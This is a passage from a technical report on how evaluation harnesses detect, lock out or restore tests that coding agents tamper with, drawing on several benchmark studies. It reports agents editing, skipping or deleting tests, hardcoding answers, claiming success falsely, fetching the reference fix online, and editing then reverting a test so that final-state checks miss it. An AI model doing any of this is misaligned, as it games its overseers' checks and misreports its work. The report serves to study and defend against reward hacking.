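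The same reasoning supports installing packages in a new environment, which would remove most of the 73 false flags that the third row adds. Tests, snapshots and configuration files are harder to replace without reviewing them first, because an agent may have had to change them, so watching for changes is most useful for these files.

### The anti-tamper scan in *Bounded Loops*

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that watches a fairly narrow set of files and checks them often. An agent, called the worker, gets a limited number of attempts at a task. After each attempt, a separate check, called the gate, accepts or rejects the work. Before any run, the task's author lists patterns for the files that the worker must not write, such as the gate's code and its reference data. The worker may write any other file in the workspace.

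The harness scans the workspace after every turn and stops the run if it finds any of the following:

- a protected file that the worker has changed or deleted;
- a new file that matches a forbidden pattern;
- for gates that run a test suite, a new or changed file that controls which tests the runner collects.

The scan runs before the gate, so work from a workspace with one of these changes never gets a verdict. In the pricing project, `tests/conftest.py` would meet the third condition and end the run, even if the agent had created it for a good reason. Bytecode caches would count as the worker's own files unless the author had listed them, so they would still need deleting.

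Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the harness with four kinds of worker that try to succeed without doing the task, and none of their work was accepted.

| What the worker does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Reports success without changing anything | The gate rejects the unchanged work |
| Edits the gate's code | The scan |
| Adds or changes test-collection settings | The scan |
| Deletes the work that the gate should examine | The gate, if it requires the work to exist |

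The scan produced only two of these results. The last one depends on how carefully the gate's author wrote it. An earlier gate for an accounting task checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category, and an empty ledger met both conditions.

The experiment shows that the scan works for the kinds of change it was designed to detect. It provides little evidence of how often a capable agent would find some other kind of change to make, because the people who built the harness also chose the four kinds of worker. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves make this criticism of gates, arguing that testing a gate with faults its author invented mainly shows that the author was consistent. Their gates accepted none of 171 deliberately broken pieces of work from the set of faults used to improve them, but accepted 14 of 60 from a new family of faults. The experiment with cheating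 workers has no comparable second round. Bhardwaj and colleagues also don't report its number of trials or rate of false alarms, so we can't tell how often the scan would stop an honest agent.

The scan covers only the workspace, and the formal model behind the harness assumes that a worker can't affect anything outside it. In another experiment, an agent accidentally broke this assumption. Asked to create a file in the current directory, it wrote the file to its own scratch directory and reported success. The gate rejected all four attempts because the workspace was unchanged. This harmed only the agent's result, but a workspace scan would also have missed a changed setting in the scratch directory.

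The harness passes only approved environment variables to agents, which also caused trouble when the list omitted one that an agent's program needed to load its configuration. The program exited without doing anything, but the log looked as though the agent had tried and failed. Anyone who restricts a grader's variables in the same way should first confirm that a known correct solution still passes.

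A watched set can also be empty by mistake. If a harness watches `tests/` and the project calls its directory `test/`, the comparison finds no differences because it has nothing to compare. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same kind of error in 14 tests of their own software, which asserted something about every item in a collection without checking that it had any items. Three of these tests were security checks that still passed after somebody disabled the features they were meant to check.

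A harness can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of files in the baseline. It can also test the check by making four harmless changes in a trusted copy of the project: editing a test, adding a configuration file, altering a cache and changing a package version. The check should flag the changes to watched files, and the rebuild should remove the others before the grader runs.

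## When a changed test file is tampering and when it is not

Whether a tamper flag indicates cheating depends partly on which of two definitions of cheating researchers use. In one experiment, all 95 episodes with edited test files count as cheating under one definition, but only about ten do under the other.

### Acts and outcomes

Any forbidden change is cheating under an *act-based* definition, even if it doesn't help the agent. An *outcome-based* definition covers only changes that make wrong work pass.

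Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, write the difference as a pair of labels. For an episode τ, A(τ) means that the final files contain a shortcut, such as an altered test or *hardcoded* answers, which a program returns for known inputs instead of computing them. G(τ) means that the work passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The labels are

act(τ) = 1[A(τ)]

outcome(τ) = 1[A(τ)] × 1[G(τ)]

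where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code, but another visible test still fails. The act label is 1 and the outcome label is 0. If the other test had passed, both labels could be 1 for the same action. Jiang and colleagues therefore train their cheating detector on the act label, arguing that training should discourage failed attempts too. *The Verification Horizon* similarly treats episodes with altered tests as invalid because of how the agent worked, whether or not the edits helped.

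The outcome label needs both of its parts, because work can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones through an honest mistake. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents a page of project rules. One rule required certain requests to carry a key that stops them from taking effect twice. OpenAI's Codex CLI applied the rule to requests that the task had not mentioned. The tests it added passed, but it scored 67.7% on the hidden tests, which never sent a key, compared with 99.0% without the rules. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but its work failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri considers the agent's reading of the rule defensible. The agent had added tests for a requirement it misunderstood, which isn't tampering.

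A shortcut alone isn't enough for the outcome label either. Hu and colleagues also required each confirmed hack to fail their second, stricter evaluator, because code written to manipulate an evaluation may never run, may have no effect, or may be unnecessary if the solution is already correct.

An act-based count needs a clear rule about what the agent may change, while an outcome-based count needs a reliable way to recognise correct work. The original tests may not be reliable enough for this, since many benchmark tests reject correct solutions.

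### Five hard cases

How much the definitions disagree depends on how strict the rule is. The table compares a complete ban on editing tests, a narrower ban on weakening them, and the outcome-based definition.

| What the agent does | Complete ban on edits | Ban on weakening tests | Outcome-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a comment to a test | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Corrects a faulty expected value | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the solution is right |
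| Updates a test for an intended change in behaviour | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the new behaviour is right |
| Skips a test | Counts | Counts | Counts only if wrong work passes as a result |
| Deletes a test after passing it | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |

A complete ban on changing tests is easy to enforce with checksums, and it makes sense for a benchmark whose tasks never require such changes. In ordinary development, it would forbid the second and third cases, which are often part of the job.

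Coding agents often change tests even during tasks that seem unlikely to affect them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes in which agents tried to make software faster, and 37% of them changed at least one test file. Of the 2,223 test files involved, 69% were existing files that the agents modified. Most of the test files that Codex modified were regenerated *golden files* (also called snapshot files) from a single project. A check for changed tests would flag all of these edits.

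The last two cases show a weakness of the outcome-based definition. An agent may skip a test because the test needs a database that isn't available in the sandbox. If the solution is correct, the skip does not inflate the score. But if nobody removes the skip, the project loses protection against future bugs, just as it would if the test were deleted. An outcome-based count leaves out this damage because it measures only whether the current work deserved to pass.

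Tampering here means changing tests so that the work is judged by a different standard, which does not exactly match either definition. Adding a comment to a test file doesn't change the standard, so it isn't tampering even if the agent was banned from editing tests. Skipping a relevant test lowers the standard, even if the agent's solution would have passed it. Correcting a faulty test also changes the standard, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether the agent had permission and whether the correction is right.

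### One edit and five deletions in EvilGenie

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents can easily cheat. It has 154 difficult programming problems. Each agent works in a directory with the problem, a solution file, the visible test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit all of these files. The researchers hid up to 30% of the test cases and checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files.

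The three coding agents tested were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 462 runs, the check found one edit and five deletions, all by Gemini CLI. None of these changes turned a wrong solution into a passing one.

Gemini made the edit after its first attempt to run the tests failed. According to its reasoning, it thought the test script handled input and output incorrectly. It changed the script and also removed the time limit on each test. Its final solution was correct and worked with the original script. Gabor and colleagues still counted this as reward hacking, partly because of the missing time limit. On a different problem, the same change could have let an overly slow solution pass.

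In the other five cases, Gemini deleted test files after its solution had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up its own temporary files. In one of these runs, it planned the deletion from the start. Gabor and colleagues called the deletions misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because they did not improve the score.

Two measures describe how well a tamper flag works. *Precision* is the share of flags that turn out to be real cases, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the check flags:

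precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP stands for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. For the six flags in this experiment, precision is 0% under the outcome-based definition, 17% under the researchers' own classification, and 100% if every edit and deletion counts as tampering.

Even by the researchers' classification, the file check found only one of about 14 reward hacks, the edited script. Their published rates correspond to about 13 other runs with hardcoded answers, none of which required a change to the test files. The models are from 2025, and six flags are too few for a stable estimate.

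### Gomez's 95 edited episodes

Gomez (2026) provides a larger sample in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* The experiment used nine EvilGenie problems with known defects in their tests. One problem, for example, can be solved with any pair of numbers that satisfies certain conditions, but its test accepts only one pair, so an agent can solve the problem correctly and still fail.

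Eight models attempted each problem five times under four conditions, for 1,440 episodes in total. At baseline, agents received only the task. In the other conditions, they also had a tool for reporting problems to a person, a written policy against reward hacking, or both. The harness compared SHA-256 digests of the test script and the test-case file from before and after each episode. Separately, a language-model judge checked the agent's final code for hardcoded answers.

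Gomez chose an act-based definition of reward hacking before analysing the results, so any change to either test file counted. This definition is unambiguous, fits a written policy better because policies forbid actions, and doesn't depend on a later decision about which solutions are correct. Gomez also checked the solutions so that readers could calculate outcome-based figures.

The digests flagged 95 episodes. The solution was correct in 70, and 10 were confirmed hacks, in which a wrong solution passed the altered tests. The remaining 15 were unresolved for this purpose. Some had wrong solutions that did not pass, and others had records the researcher could not classify.

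| Condition | Edited episodes | Correct solution | Confirmed hack | Unresolved | Precision with unresolved cases | Precision without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 6% | 6% |
| Reporting tool | 22 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 9% | 11% |
| Policy | 23 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 13% | 14% |
| Tool and policy | 15 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 20% | 33% |
| Total | 95 | 70 | 10 | 15 | 11% | 13% |

The flag's outcome-based precision is therefore 10/95 (10.5%) if the denominator includes the 15 unresolved cases and 10/80 (12.5%) if it doesn't. If all 15 were hacks, precision would be 26%, but that figure is too high because some of those solutions didn't pass. Under the act-based definition, precision is 100%, but only because that definition counts every edit as tampering.

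These low figures partly reflect the choice of problems. An agent has an unusually good reason to edit a faulty test that fails a correct solution. On nine control problems with sound tests, reward hacking at baseline was close to zero. A tamper flag on a problem with sound tests may therefore be more likely to indicate cheating, but this experiment has too few such cases to measure the difference.

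How well the measures appear to have worked also depends on the definition. With both the tool and the policy, episodes with edited tests fell from 35 to 15. But confirmed hacks went from two to three, and the whole reduction came from episodes with correct solutions. There were too few confirmed hacks to show whether the measures prevented harmful edits. The drop in hardcoding, from 50 episodes to four, is stronger evidence in their favour.

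Whether the baseline edits were forbidden is also debatable. The instructions told agents to keep working until their solution passed all the tests, and said they could edit files. Only agents in two of the conditions received a policy against changing tests. That policy covered assertions, expected values and the scope of the tests, so adding a comment would have changed the digest without violating the policy.

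Counts based on outcomes can also be wrong. Gomez checked whether solutions were correct using programs that Claude Fable 5 had written from the problem statements. An earlier version of the data, which included a fifth condition, listed 21 confirmed hacks. A comparison with programs written by another model, GLM-5.2, showed that ten of these solutions were correct and that an outdated checking program had wrongly rejected them. Correcting this error nearly halved the number of confirmed hacks but left the number of changed digests the same.

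#### What the digests missed

At baseline, the digests caught 35 of the 85 reward hacks, a recall of 41%. The other 50 were hardcoded solutions that left the test files untouched. The judge was given the problem and the final code but not the changes to the tests. It caught 51 of the 85, including only one that the digests also caught. Across all four conditions, the judge labelled the code in 93 of the 95 edited episodes either legitimate or a heuristic (a shortcut that might be acceptable).

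The 85 cases are those that at least one of these methods found. If both methods missed some of the same hacks, the true recall of each is lower.

Recall also depends on how agents cheat, so a figure from one set of agents and tasks is a poor guide to recall on another. With the tool and policy in place, test edits made up 15 of the 19 remaining hacks, so the recall of the same digest check rose to 79%. Jiang and colleagues' prompts encouraged a small model to get a passing result by any means and allowed it to edit the tests. In their test data from this setting, 98.2% of the episodes with shortcuts involved modified tests. In a second setting the tests were read-only, so all the shortcuts were elsewhere and a check of the test files would have found none of them.

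#### Which models edited tests, and whether they disclosed it

Two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro committed all ten confirmed hacks. Gemini 3.5 Flash edited tests in 24 episodes without a confirmed hack, and four of the eight models never edited them. Precision may therefore be quite different for another mix of models. The setup may also have contributed to this concentration, because the three OpenAI models lacked the text-editing tool that the others had. They made one edit between them, although they could still edit files through the command line.

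Agents mentioned only three of the 95 edits in their submitted answers. Two of those three were among the 70 edits with correct solutions, and none were among the ten confirmed hacks. Failing to mention an edit is therefore weak evidence of cheating, because agents that had solved the problem rarely mentioned theirs either.

The agents' reasoning and code comments were more informative than their final messages. Including the fifth condition, 103 episodes had an edited test and a correct solution. In 68 of them, a language-model classifier found that the agent had expressed concern about the tests. Someone reviewing a flag should read the reasoning and code comments as well as the final message.

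### Attempted and effective hacks in FrogNano

The digest check in Gomez's experiment covered two files that no agent needed to change. Test edits are routine in real projects, so a rule that flags suspicious activity needs a second stage to sort the flagged cases. *FrogNano* describes such a process for a small coding agent working on SWE-bench tasks.

Simple rules searched 2,499 runs for suspicious commands, test edits and claims of success, and flagged 546. Three language models then reviewed the flagged runs and confirmed 31 as reward hacking by majority vote, a precision of 5.7%. This figure doesn't measure the precision of a file check, because the rules also flagged activities such as reading the project's history and downloading code. Recall is unknown because the models did not review the other 1,953 runs.

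#### Weakening a test and adapting it

To decide whether an agent had weakened a test or adapted it to a correct change, the reviewers mainly checked whether the developers' own fix would satisfy the new assertion. In SymPy, a mathematics library, an existing test expected an error when a program asked for the minimum of no values. The developers' fix returned a value instead, so an agent that changed the test to expect a value had adapted it correctly.

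An edit most clearly weakens a test when it removes an assertion or makes one accept more results than before. For example, changing "the total is 108" to "the total is 108 or 110" weakens the test because 108 still passes and now 110, a wrong result, does too. Changing it to "the total is 110" makes the test different but just as strict.

A changed test can be as strict as the original and still be wrong, if the agent misunderstood the task and changed the test to match its mistake. It may be impossible to tell from the files alone whether such an agent made an honest mistake. *FrogNano* describes about five of its judgements as close to this boundary. If all five are among the 31 confirmed cases, they make up about a sixth of them.

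#### Present and effective

*FrogNano* labels a behaviour *present* if there is enough evidence that it occurred, and *effective* if it could plausibly have changed the score. The most common confirmed hack was weakening a test that the harness replaced before grading, which was present but not effective. It would count as effective if the harness did not replace the test.

This differs slightly from the act-based and outcome-based definitions. "Effective" refers to what a behaviour could have done, and does not require proof that the solution was wrong or that it passed because of the behaviour.

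#### Two sets of figures that do not fit together

The 31 confirmed cases are 1.2% of 2,499 runs, but the same appendix gives an attempt rate of 3.07%, which would be about 77 runs. The two figures must therefore measure different things or come from different sets of runs.

The higher rate may come from a different set of runs. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and *FrogNano* averages its main results over three attempts at each, for a total of 1,500 runs. A count of 46 cases in those runs would give 3.07%, but this is a guess because the figure's denominator is not given. The rate might also count behaviours instead of runs, as one run can contain several. Either way, confirmed attempts are uncommon and much rarer than flags.

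The main text and appendix also conflict on whether any attempts succeeded. The main text reports that no solutions resulted from hacking and that the harness and infrastructure blocked every attempt. But the appendix calls one case "confirmed effective". In that case, the agent looked up the developers' fix online, submitted nearly the same code and received full marks.

The definition of "effective" partly resolves the conflict because it allows for behaviour that didn't cause the result, and the agent might have solved the problem without looking up the fix. But the harness did not block the lookup, and replacing tests could not have prevented it. The example may also come from a run outside the main count. The claim of no successful hacks is well supported for edits to tests that the harness replaced, but not for hacking in general. A check for changed tests would not have helped here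 because the agent's submission did not change any. Restricting network access would address the problem more directly.

### Reviewing a flag

Only about 5% to 15% of flags are tampering, so a reviewer has to dismiss most of them and should be able to dismiss the easy ones quickly. The procedure below starts with checks a program can do and ends with the harder judgements.

1. **Compare the contents.** Look at the text before and after the change. Dismiss differences in layout and ordinary comments. For code, a program can compare *syntax trees*, which represent the structure of the code without its spacing or comments. For data files, it can compare the parsed values. Some tools read instructions from comments, so check any comments of that kind separately.
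2. **Check what the agent was allowed to do.** Read the task and any rules that the agent received. If the task asked for a change in behaviour, find the tests that should change with it. If the agent broke a rule, record that even if the edit was harmless.
3. **Classify each change to the assertions.** Look for checks that the agent removed, skipped, loosened or replaced with a different expected value. Check new tests too, since an assertion that can never fail provides no evidence. Then look for changes to settings that affect which tests run or how they report failures.
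4. **Work out whether the change could have affected the result.** Find out which version of the test the grader used. If it used the altered version, run the original against the agent's code. A different result shows that the edit mattered, but the original test may be the faulty one.
5. **Judge the purpose and correctness of the change.** Compare the new assertions with the task and, if there is one, a trusted solution. Read the agent's reasoning and commands from around the time of the edit. Allow "unclear" as an answer.

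The third step can be difficult when a test uses *mocks*, simple stand-ins for parts of a program. An agent might mock a slow network service, which is normal, or it might mock the calculation that the test is supposed to check. The assertion could look identical in both cases. Mocks are too common for their presence alone to be suspicious. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* reports that 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

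A language model can make many of these judgments if given the right evidence. Jiang and colleagues gave their judge the problem, the original and final tests, a comparison of the syntax trees, the agent's code and the test results. People who checked 305 of the labels, with help from a language model, agreed with 97% of them. The cheating in that dataset was often blatant and the programs were short, so agreement may be lower on large projects. In *FrogNano*, the three reviewing models agreed 93% of the time on whether a run was a hack. Their instructions treated a false accusation as worse than an uncertain answer, so they may have missed some real cases.

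People should review the confirmed and unclear cases, along with a random sample of those the model dismissed. The sample is needed to estimate how many real cases the model missed. The final record should state separately whether the agent broke a rule, whether the change affected the result and whether the solution was correct. Researchers can then calculate both act-based and outcome-based rates without reviewing the episodes again.

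In the pricing project, the bytecode caches can be dismissed in the first step, which leaves the changed total and the new configuration file. The expected total went from 108 to 110. The new assertion is as strict as the old one, so the reviewer has to work out the correct price. Suppose the order costs 100 before tax. If the project's rules set the tax at 10%, the original test would reject the agent's correct fix. If the tax is 8%, the agent changed a correct test to match wrong code, and its reasoning may show whether it knew. The reviewer also has to read `tests/conftest.py`. If the file only provides sample orders for several tests, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If it changes which tests run or turns failures into passes, a person should review the episode even if the price calculation is correct.

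## Whether locking or restoring tests makes detection unnecessary

Reviewing tamper flags takes time, and most turn out to be innocent. If a harness ensures that altered tests never affect the score, detecting them may be unnecessary, depending on how the harness protects the tests and whether anyone wants to know more about an episode than its score.

### Four ways to handle tests that an agent could change

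A harness can forbid edits to the tests, restore the original tests before grading, apply only the permitted parts of the agent's work to a clean copy, or leave the change in place and flag it.

| Response | Can the agent change the test? | Which version produces the score? | What happens to a justified test change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the write | No | The original | The agent cannot make it |
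| Restore before grading | Yes | The original | The harness discards it |
| Apply permitted changes to a clean copy | Yes | The original, unless the harness permits changes to that file | The harness discards it, with the same exception |
| Flag the change | Yes | The agent's version | It counts, subject to review |

#### Forbidding the write

Telling an agent not to modify tests does not lock them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, and told them not to modify the tests. On one version of the benchmark, modifying tests still accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder.

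File permissions are firmer, but a program that can write to a directory can usually delete a read-only file there and replace it. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of agents that remember earlier sessions, describes one remedy. In part of the experiment, a protected file belonged to a different user and was in a "sticky" directory, where ordinary users cannot delete or rename files they do not own. An agent with administrator rights could still get around this. A read-only mount set up from outside the container is safer if the agent cannot change mounts, but the test runner then needs somewhere else to write its caches.

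An agent that tries to edit a locked test gets an error and can change its plan. Restoring tests afterwards gives the agent no such signal, so it may edit a test, see the edited version pass and finish with code that later fails the original test.

#### Restoring the originals

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a careful version of restoration for SWE-bench tasks. After the agent's process exits, the harness does the following:

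1. It restores every existing file that the developers' test changes will modify.
2. It deletes any file that the agent created at a path where those changes add a new one.
3. It applies the test changes.
4. It asks pytest to list the tests without running them, to confirm that pytest can find them.

If the test changes still don't apply, the harness records a failure and the reason, because the files it would be grading are no longer reliable.

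The first step takes the originals from HEAD, but the starting commit is safer if agents might commit their work. The rule for failures is also strict, since an honest agent could lose credit if it happened to give a new test the same name as the developers did and the harness could not remove the file.

*WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, avoids some of these conflicts. Its evaluator can build the hidden version of a test file from the clean starting code in a temporary directory, then copy only that file into the workspace for grading, so the agent's edits to the same file can't interfere. Neither method replaces test files that the developers' changes don't modify, which is the gap in SWE-bench-style grading that *FrogNano* points out.

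#### Applying permitted changes to a clean copy

The harness can instead start from the original project and add only the changes it is willing to accept. Let C be the set of paths that the agent may change. The state that the harness grades is then

S_graded(p) = S1(p) if p is in C, and S0(p) otherwise

Under restoration, an unlisted file keeps the agent's version, and the gap may go unnoticed for years. Using a clean copy instead returns unlisted files to their original state. If an honest solution needed to change one of those files, it fails, and running a known correct solution through the harness should reveal the omission.

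*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an automated version. Each task has a list of outputs, and the harness moves only those into a separate sandbox that holds the tests. It then checks that a solver can still complete the task, in case the list is too short.

The harness should filter test files out of the agent's patch. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reproduces a prompt for mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent, that tells the agent to submit a patch with source files and no test files. This instruction keeps test files out of the patch only if the agent follows it.

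In the pricing project, C could be the directory `src/` without its bytecode caches. The harness would then discard the new expected total, `tests/conftest.py` and all the caches. The clean copy would not include the changed settings file in the home directory. The agent's correct fix would also fail if the original total of 108 was wrong.

### Scoring the same work twice

A harness can grade the same code twice, once with the agent's tests and once with the originals, using a separate clean copy each time, and compare the results.

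| With the agent's tests | With the originals | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The edits made no difference to this score |
| Pass | Fail | The agent weakened a test, updated it for an intended change, corrected a faulty one, or matched it to a wrong solution |
| Fail | Pass | The agent added a stricter test, or broke one |
| Fail | Fail | The agent did not solve the task, or something else stops both sets from running |

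The second row matters most for tampering. It shows that the edits affected the results, but not which tests were right. The two runs should be compared test by test, because a deleted test has a result in only one of them.

If the agent left the tests alone, the two sets are identical and the scores will agree, even for a program that hardcodes the expected answers. Double scoring can expose hardcoding only if the second set contains something the agent hasn't seen. Hu and colleagues' study uses a stricter second evaluator as a similar check. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh copied each agent's final files and ran tests on the copy that matched the specification, and every cheat failed them.

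A third run can help when the agent has written new tests. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) separates an agent's test changes from its other changes and runs the tests on different versions of the code, including one without the agent's fix. A new test that passes on the faulty code does not show that the agent repaired anything.

Replays can fail for irrelevant reasons. A new test may import a function that exists only in the agent's fix, which causes an import error on the old code. The study labels these cases separately. It also keeps the helper files that a test reads, because the test may not work without them. Double scoring has a similar problem when it runs old tests on new code. If the task was to rename a function, the original tests may still use the old name.

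### The case for prevention alone

Someone who thinks detection is a waste of effort could argue as follows:

1. The people who build a harness can identify everything that the grader uses.
2. They can lock or replace all of it without obstructing honest work.
3. Tampering then cannot raise the score.
4. Therefore, detecting tampering adds nothing.

The argument for restoring tests instead of detecting changes is strong for a benchmark with self-contained tasks. Restoring a file takes little work, and no one has to judge what the agent meant, because the result is the same whether it was cheating, confused or tidying up.

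#### RewardHackingAgents

The most direct test of the third premise comes from Atinafu and Cohen's *RewardHackingAgents*, from March 2026. Agents had to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, image classification and sentiment analysis. They could cheat in two ways, by changing the evaluation code or by reading test data during training (*leakage*). Atinafu and Cohen compared four regimes:

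| Regime | Code that produces the score | Test data during training | Scripted evaluator edits that succeeded | Scripted leakage that succeeded | Ordinary episodes compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mutable` | The agent's copy | Readable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| `evalhashlock` | A clean external copy | Readable | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| `train_deny` | The agent's copy | Blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
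| `full_locked` | A clean external copy | Blocked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment used two language models. For each model and regime, there were 120 episodes with a scripted attacker, 120 with a control agent that made no edits, and 240 with "natural" agents that were not instructed to cheat, for a total of 3,840 episodes. The detectors raised no false alarms in the control episodes.

Locking fully stopped the attack it was built for, since no evaluator edit affected a score that came from clean external code. Agents could still edit the evaluator, so this "locking" is closer to what this report calls restoration, and the harness still recorded whether the evaluator's hash had changed. Locking the evaluator did not stop leakage, which needed its own defence.

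The natural agents edited the evaluator in exactly half of their episodes with both models, and never tried to read the test data. An exact 50% is suspicious because the figure pools equal numbers of episodes from two versions of the agent, and we would see the same result if one version edited the evaluator every time and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen don't give separate figures. If that is the explanation, the rate may mostly reflect how they prompted one of the agents. The models were also small and old, so the result is weak evidence about how often current agents tamper. The evidence that clean grading code neutralises edits is much better, because that depends almost entirely on the harness rather than the model.

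With natural agents, the two regimes that used clean evaluation code increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. In the control episodes, `full_locked` added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to natural agents triggering more evaluations, each with its own trusted checks. A harness that grades only once, after the agent has finished, would probably add closer to 2%.

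#### Can the harness protect everything?

Locking protects only what someone thought to lock, which can leave out settings, packages and processes far from the test directory. Even basic protection is often missing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares an ordinary environment with one that has protected evaluation paths, stricter parsing and reduced file access. It describes these measures as technically simple but rarely used in public benchmarks.

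If nobody knew that a file mattered, it probably isn't being watched for changes either, so such files are a weak argument for detection over locking. Detection has an advantage when people know that a file might matter but can't lock it without getting in the way of the agent's work. For example, an agent may need to install packages, and a harness can allow this while recording what changed.

#### Does protection obstruct honest work?

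On its SWE-bench tasks, *ImpossibleBench* compared giving agents read and write access to the tests, read-only access, and no access. It enforced read-only access by reverting any edited tests during scoring.

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions general enough to accommodate unexpected tests. But agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they had lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks. It was particularly effective at preventing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. The researchers recommend one of these two restrictions wherever feasible.

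Locking or restoring tests suits tasks that come with tests the agent has no need to change. In everyday development, agents often do need to change tests, and about 60% of the pull requests involving agents change test code. A harness that restores an outdated test will reject correct work. A human could approve each exception in advance, but somebody would have to know which tests need to change before the agent has looked at the code.

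#### How much cheating does a lock prevent?

Read-only tests didn't stop agents from hardcoding answers or from making values compare as equal when they weren't. This doesn't contradict the third premise, which concerns only tampering. But how much a lock helps depends on how much of an agent's cheating is tampering, which varies widely. *The Memory Trap* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests in 21% of sessions on impossible tasks, and in 68% when it had a memory of earlier sessions. For Claude Fable 5, the rates were 11% and 14%. In Ghosh's experiment with newer Claude models, every cheat was in the solution, so restoring the visible tests would have prevented none of them.

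### What an attempt reveals

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the score is all that matters. A restored test gives the same score to an agent that failed without tampering and one that tried to remove the assertion it couldn't satisfy. Anyone deciding whether to use the agent in a repository without locked tests would want to know whether it had tried to tamper with them.

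An edit can also reveal a problem with the task. In a pilot for *Truthgate*, Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, projects with two tests that contradicted each other. When the instructions didn't forbid changing tests, the model edited one of the two in nine of 12 runs and mentioned the edit in its report each time. A harness that quietly restored those tests would have recorded nine failures and no sign that the tests were at fault. It was more useful to tell the model to leave the tests alone and report if they could not all pass. With that instruction, it reported the failure in all 12 runs.

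Detection can also show whether a lock is working. If a test sits on a read-only mount and its digest changes anyway, either the lock has failed or the harness has a bug. Honest work can't produce such a change, so the flag has few innocent explanations and deserves immediate attention. Because the lock removes most false alarms, locking and detection work better together than the argument for prevention suggests.

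Collecting this information takes little extra work. A harness that filters a patch already has the list of rejected changes, and one that restores tests can hash them before doing so. Hashes taken after restoration would always match the originals.

Comparing the final files won't reveal every attempt to change a test. In three of Ghosh's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the impossible assertion so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the original text in its next action, so the edit appeared only in the record of individual actions.

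#### Signed RL Environments

Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, combines prevention and detection in one reward. (RL is *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others.) In one task, an agent has to complete a small library for ordering version numbers and then report its test results honestly. Of the 17 visible tests, a correct solution passes 16 and always fails the last. The reward is 1 only if all three of these conditions are met:

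- The code gives correct answers in hidden cases.
- The supplied tests, their data and `pyproject.toml` still have their original SHA-256 digests, and the agent has added no tests or pytest configuration.
- The agent's report matches its last test run on the final code.

For the third condition, the harness also reruns the visible assertions in an isolated environment. An edited test can't change that result, and the agent loses the reward for editing it anyway. This penalty is fair here because the instructions allow the agent to change only one file, but it would be a bad rule for a task that required new tests.

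Before using the grader, Ghosh also checks that honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats score 0. The two released tasks with their own test scripts have four honest solutions and 40 cheats between them, and whenever someone finds a new hole, the cheat that used it is added to the list. The honest solutions are needed because a grader that rejected everything would also block every cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the version-number task in all 16 episodes without taking a shortcut. Ghosh acknowledges that one form of special-casing could still pass, and that a model trained against these graders might find holes that don't show up in ordinary use.

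A record of rule-breaking can be useful even when the result is correct. In another task, agents had to replace a leaked key without opening certain files that held other secrets. They opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes, typically while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the key. A check of the final state would have missed this. With one added paragraph restating the limit for that search, the number fell to 0 of 24. The paragraph helped because it addressed the step where the record showed agents were going wrong.

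### The objection that flags are noisy and late

Defenders of prevention can reasonably reply that detection produces mostly false alarms and catches tampering only after the agent has acted, when nobody can undo it. In the studies with usable figures, only about 5% to 15% of flags were tampering.

The noise is a real drawback, and a large training run probably produces too many flags for people to read them all. Double scoring can reduce the work, because a program can set aside the episodes where both sets of tests agree. People can then focus on the disagreements and check a sample of the rest. This filter would be a poor one for studying how often agents break rules, because it would set aside attempts that didn't affect the score.

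Late detection is less of a problem in grading than in live work. A score is also computed after the episode, so a flag is in time if the harness raises it before anyone publishes the score or trains on it. In live work, the agent may have already deployed its code or deleted a customer's data, and then a flag mainly helps with the investigation.

Telling an agent that it will be checked may also change what it does. Ghosh found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times on 60 impossible tasks with the ordinary prompt. Adding a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript reduced this to eight. Saying that a person would review the work, or that the session was recorded, reduced it to six. A plain instruction not to special-case tests worked best, with one cheat. It didn't mention any observer, so the prospect of being caught may not explain the other reductions. All the cheats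 were in the solution code, so it isn't clear that the same sentences would reduce test edits.

### What to do with a flagged episode

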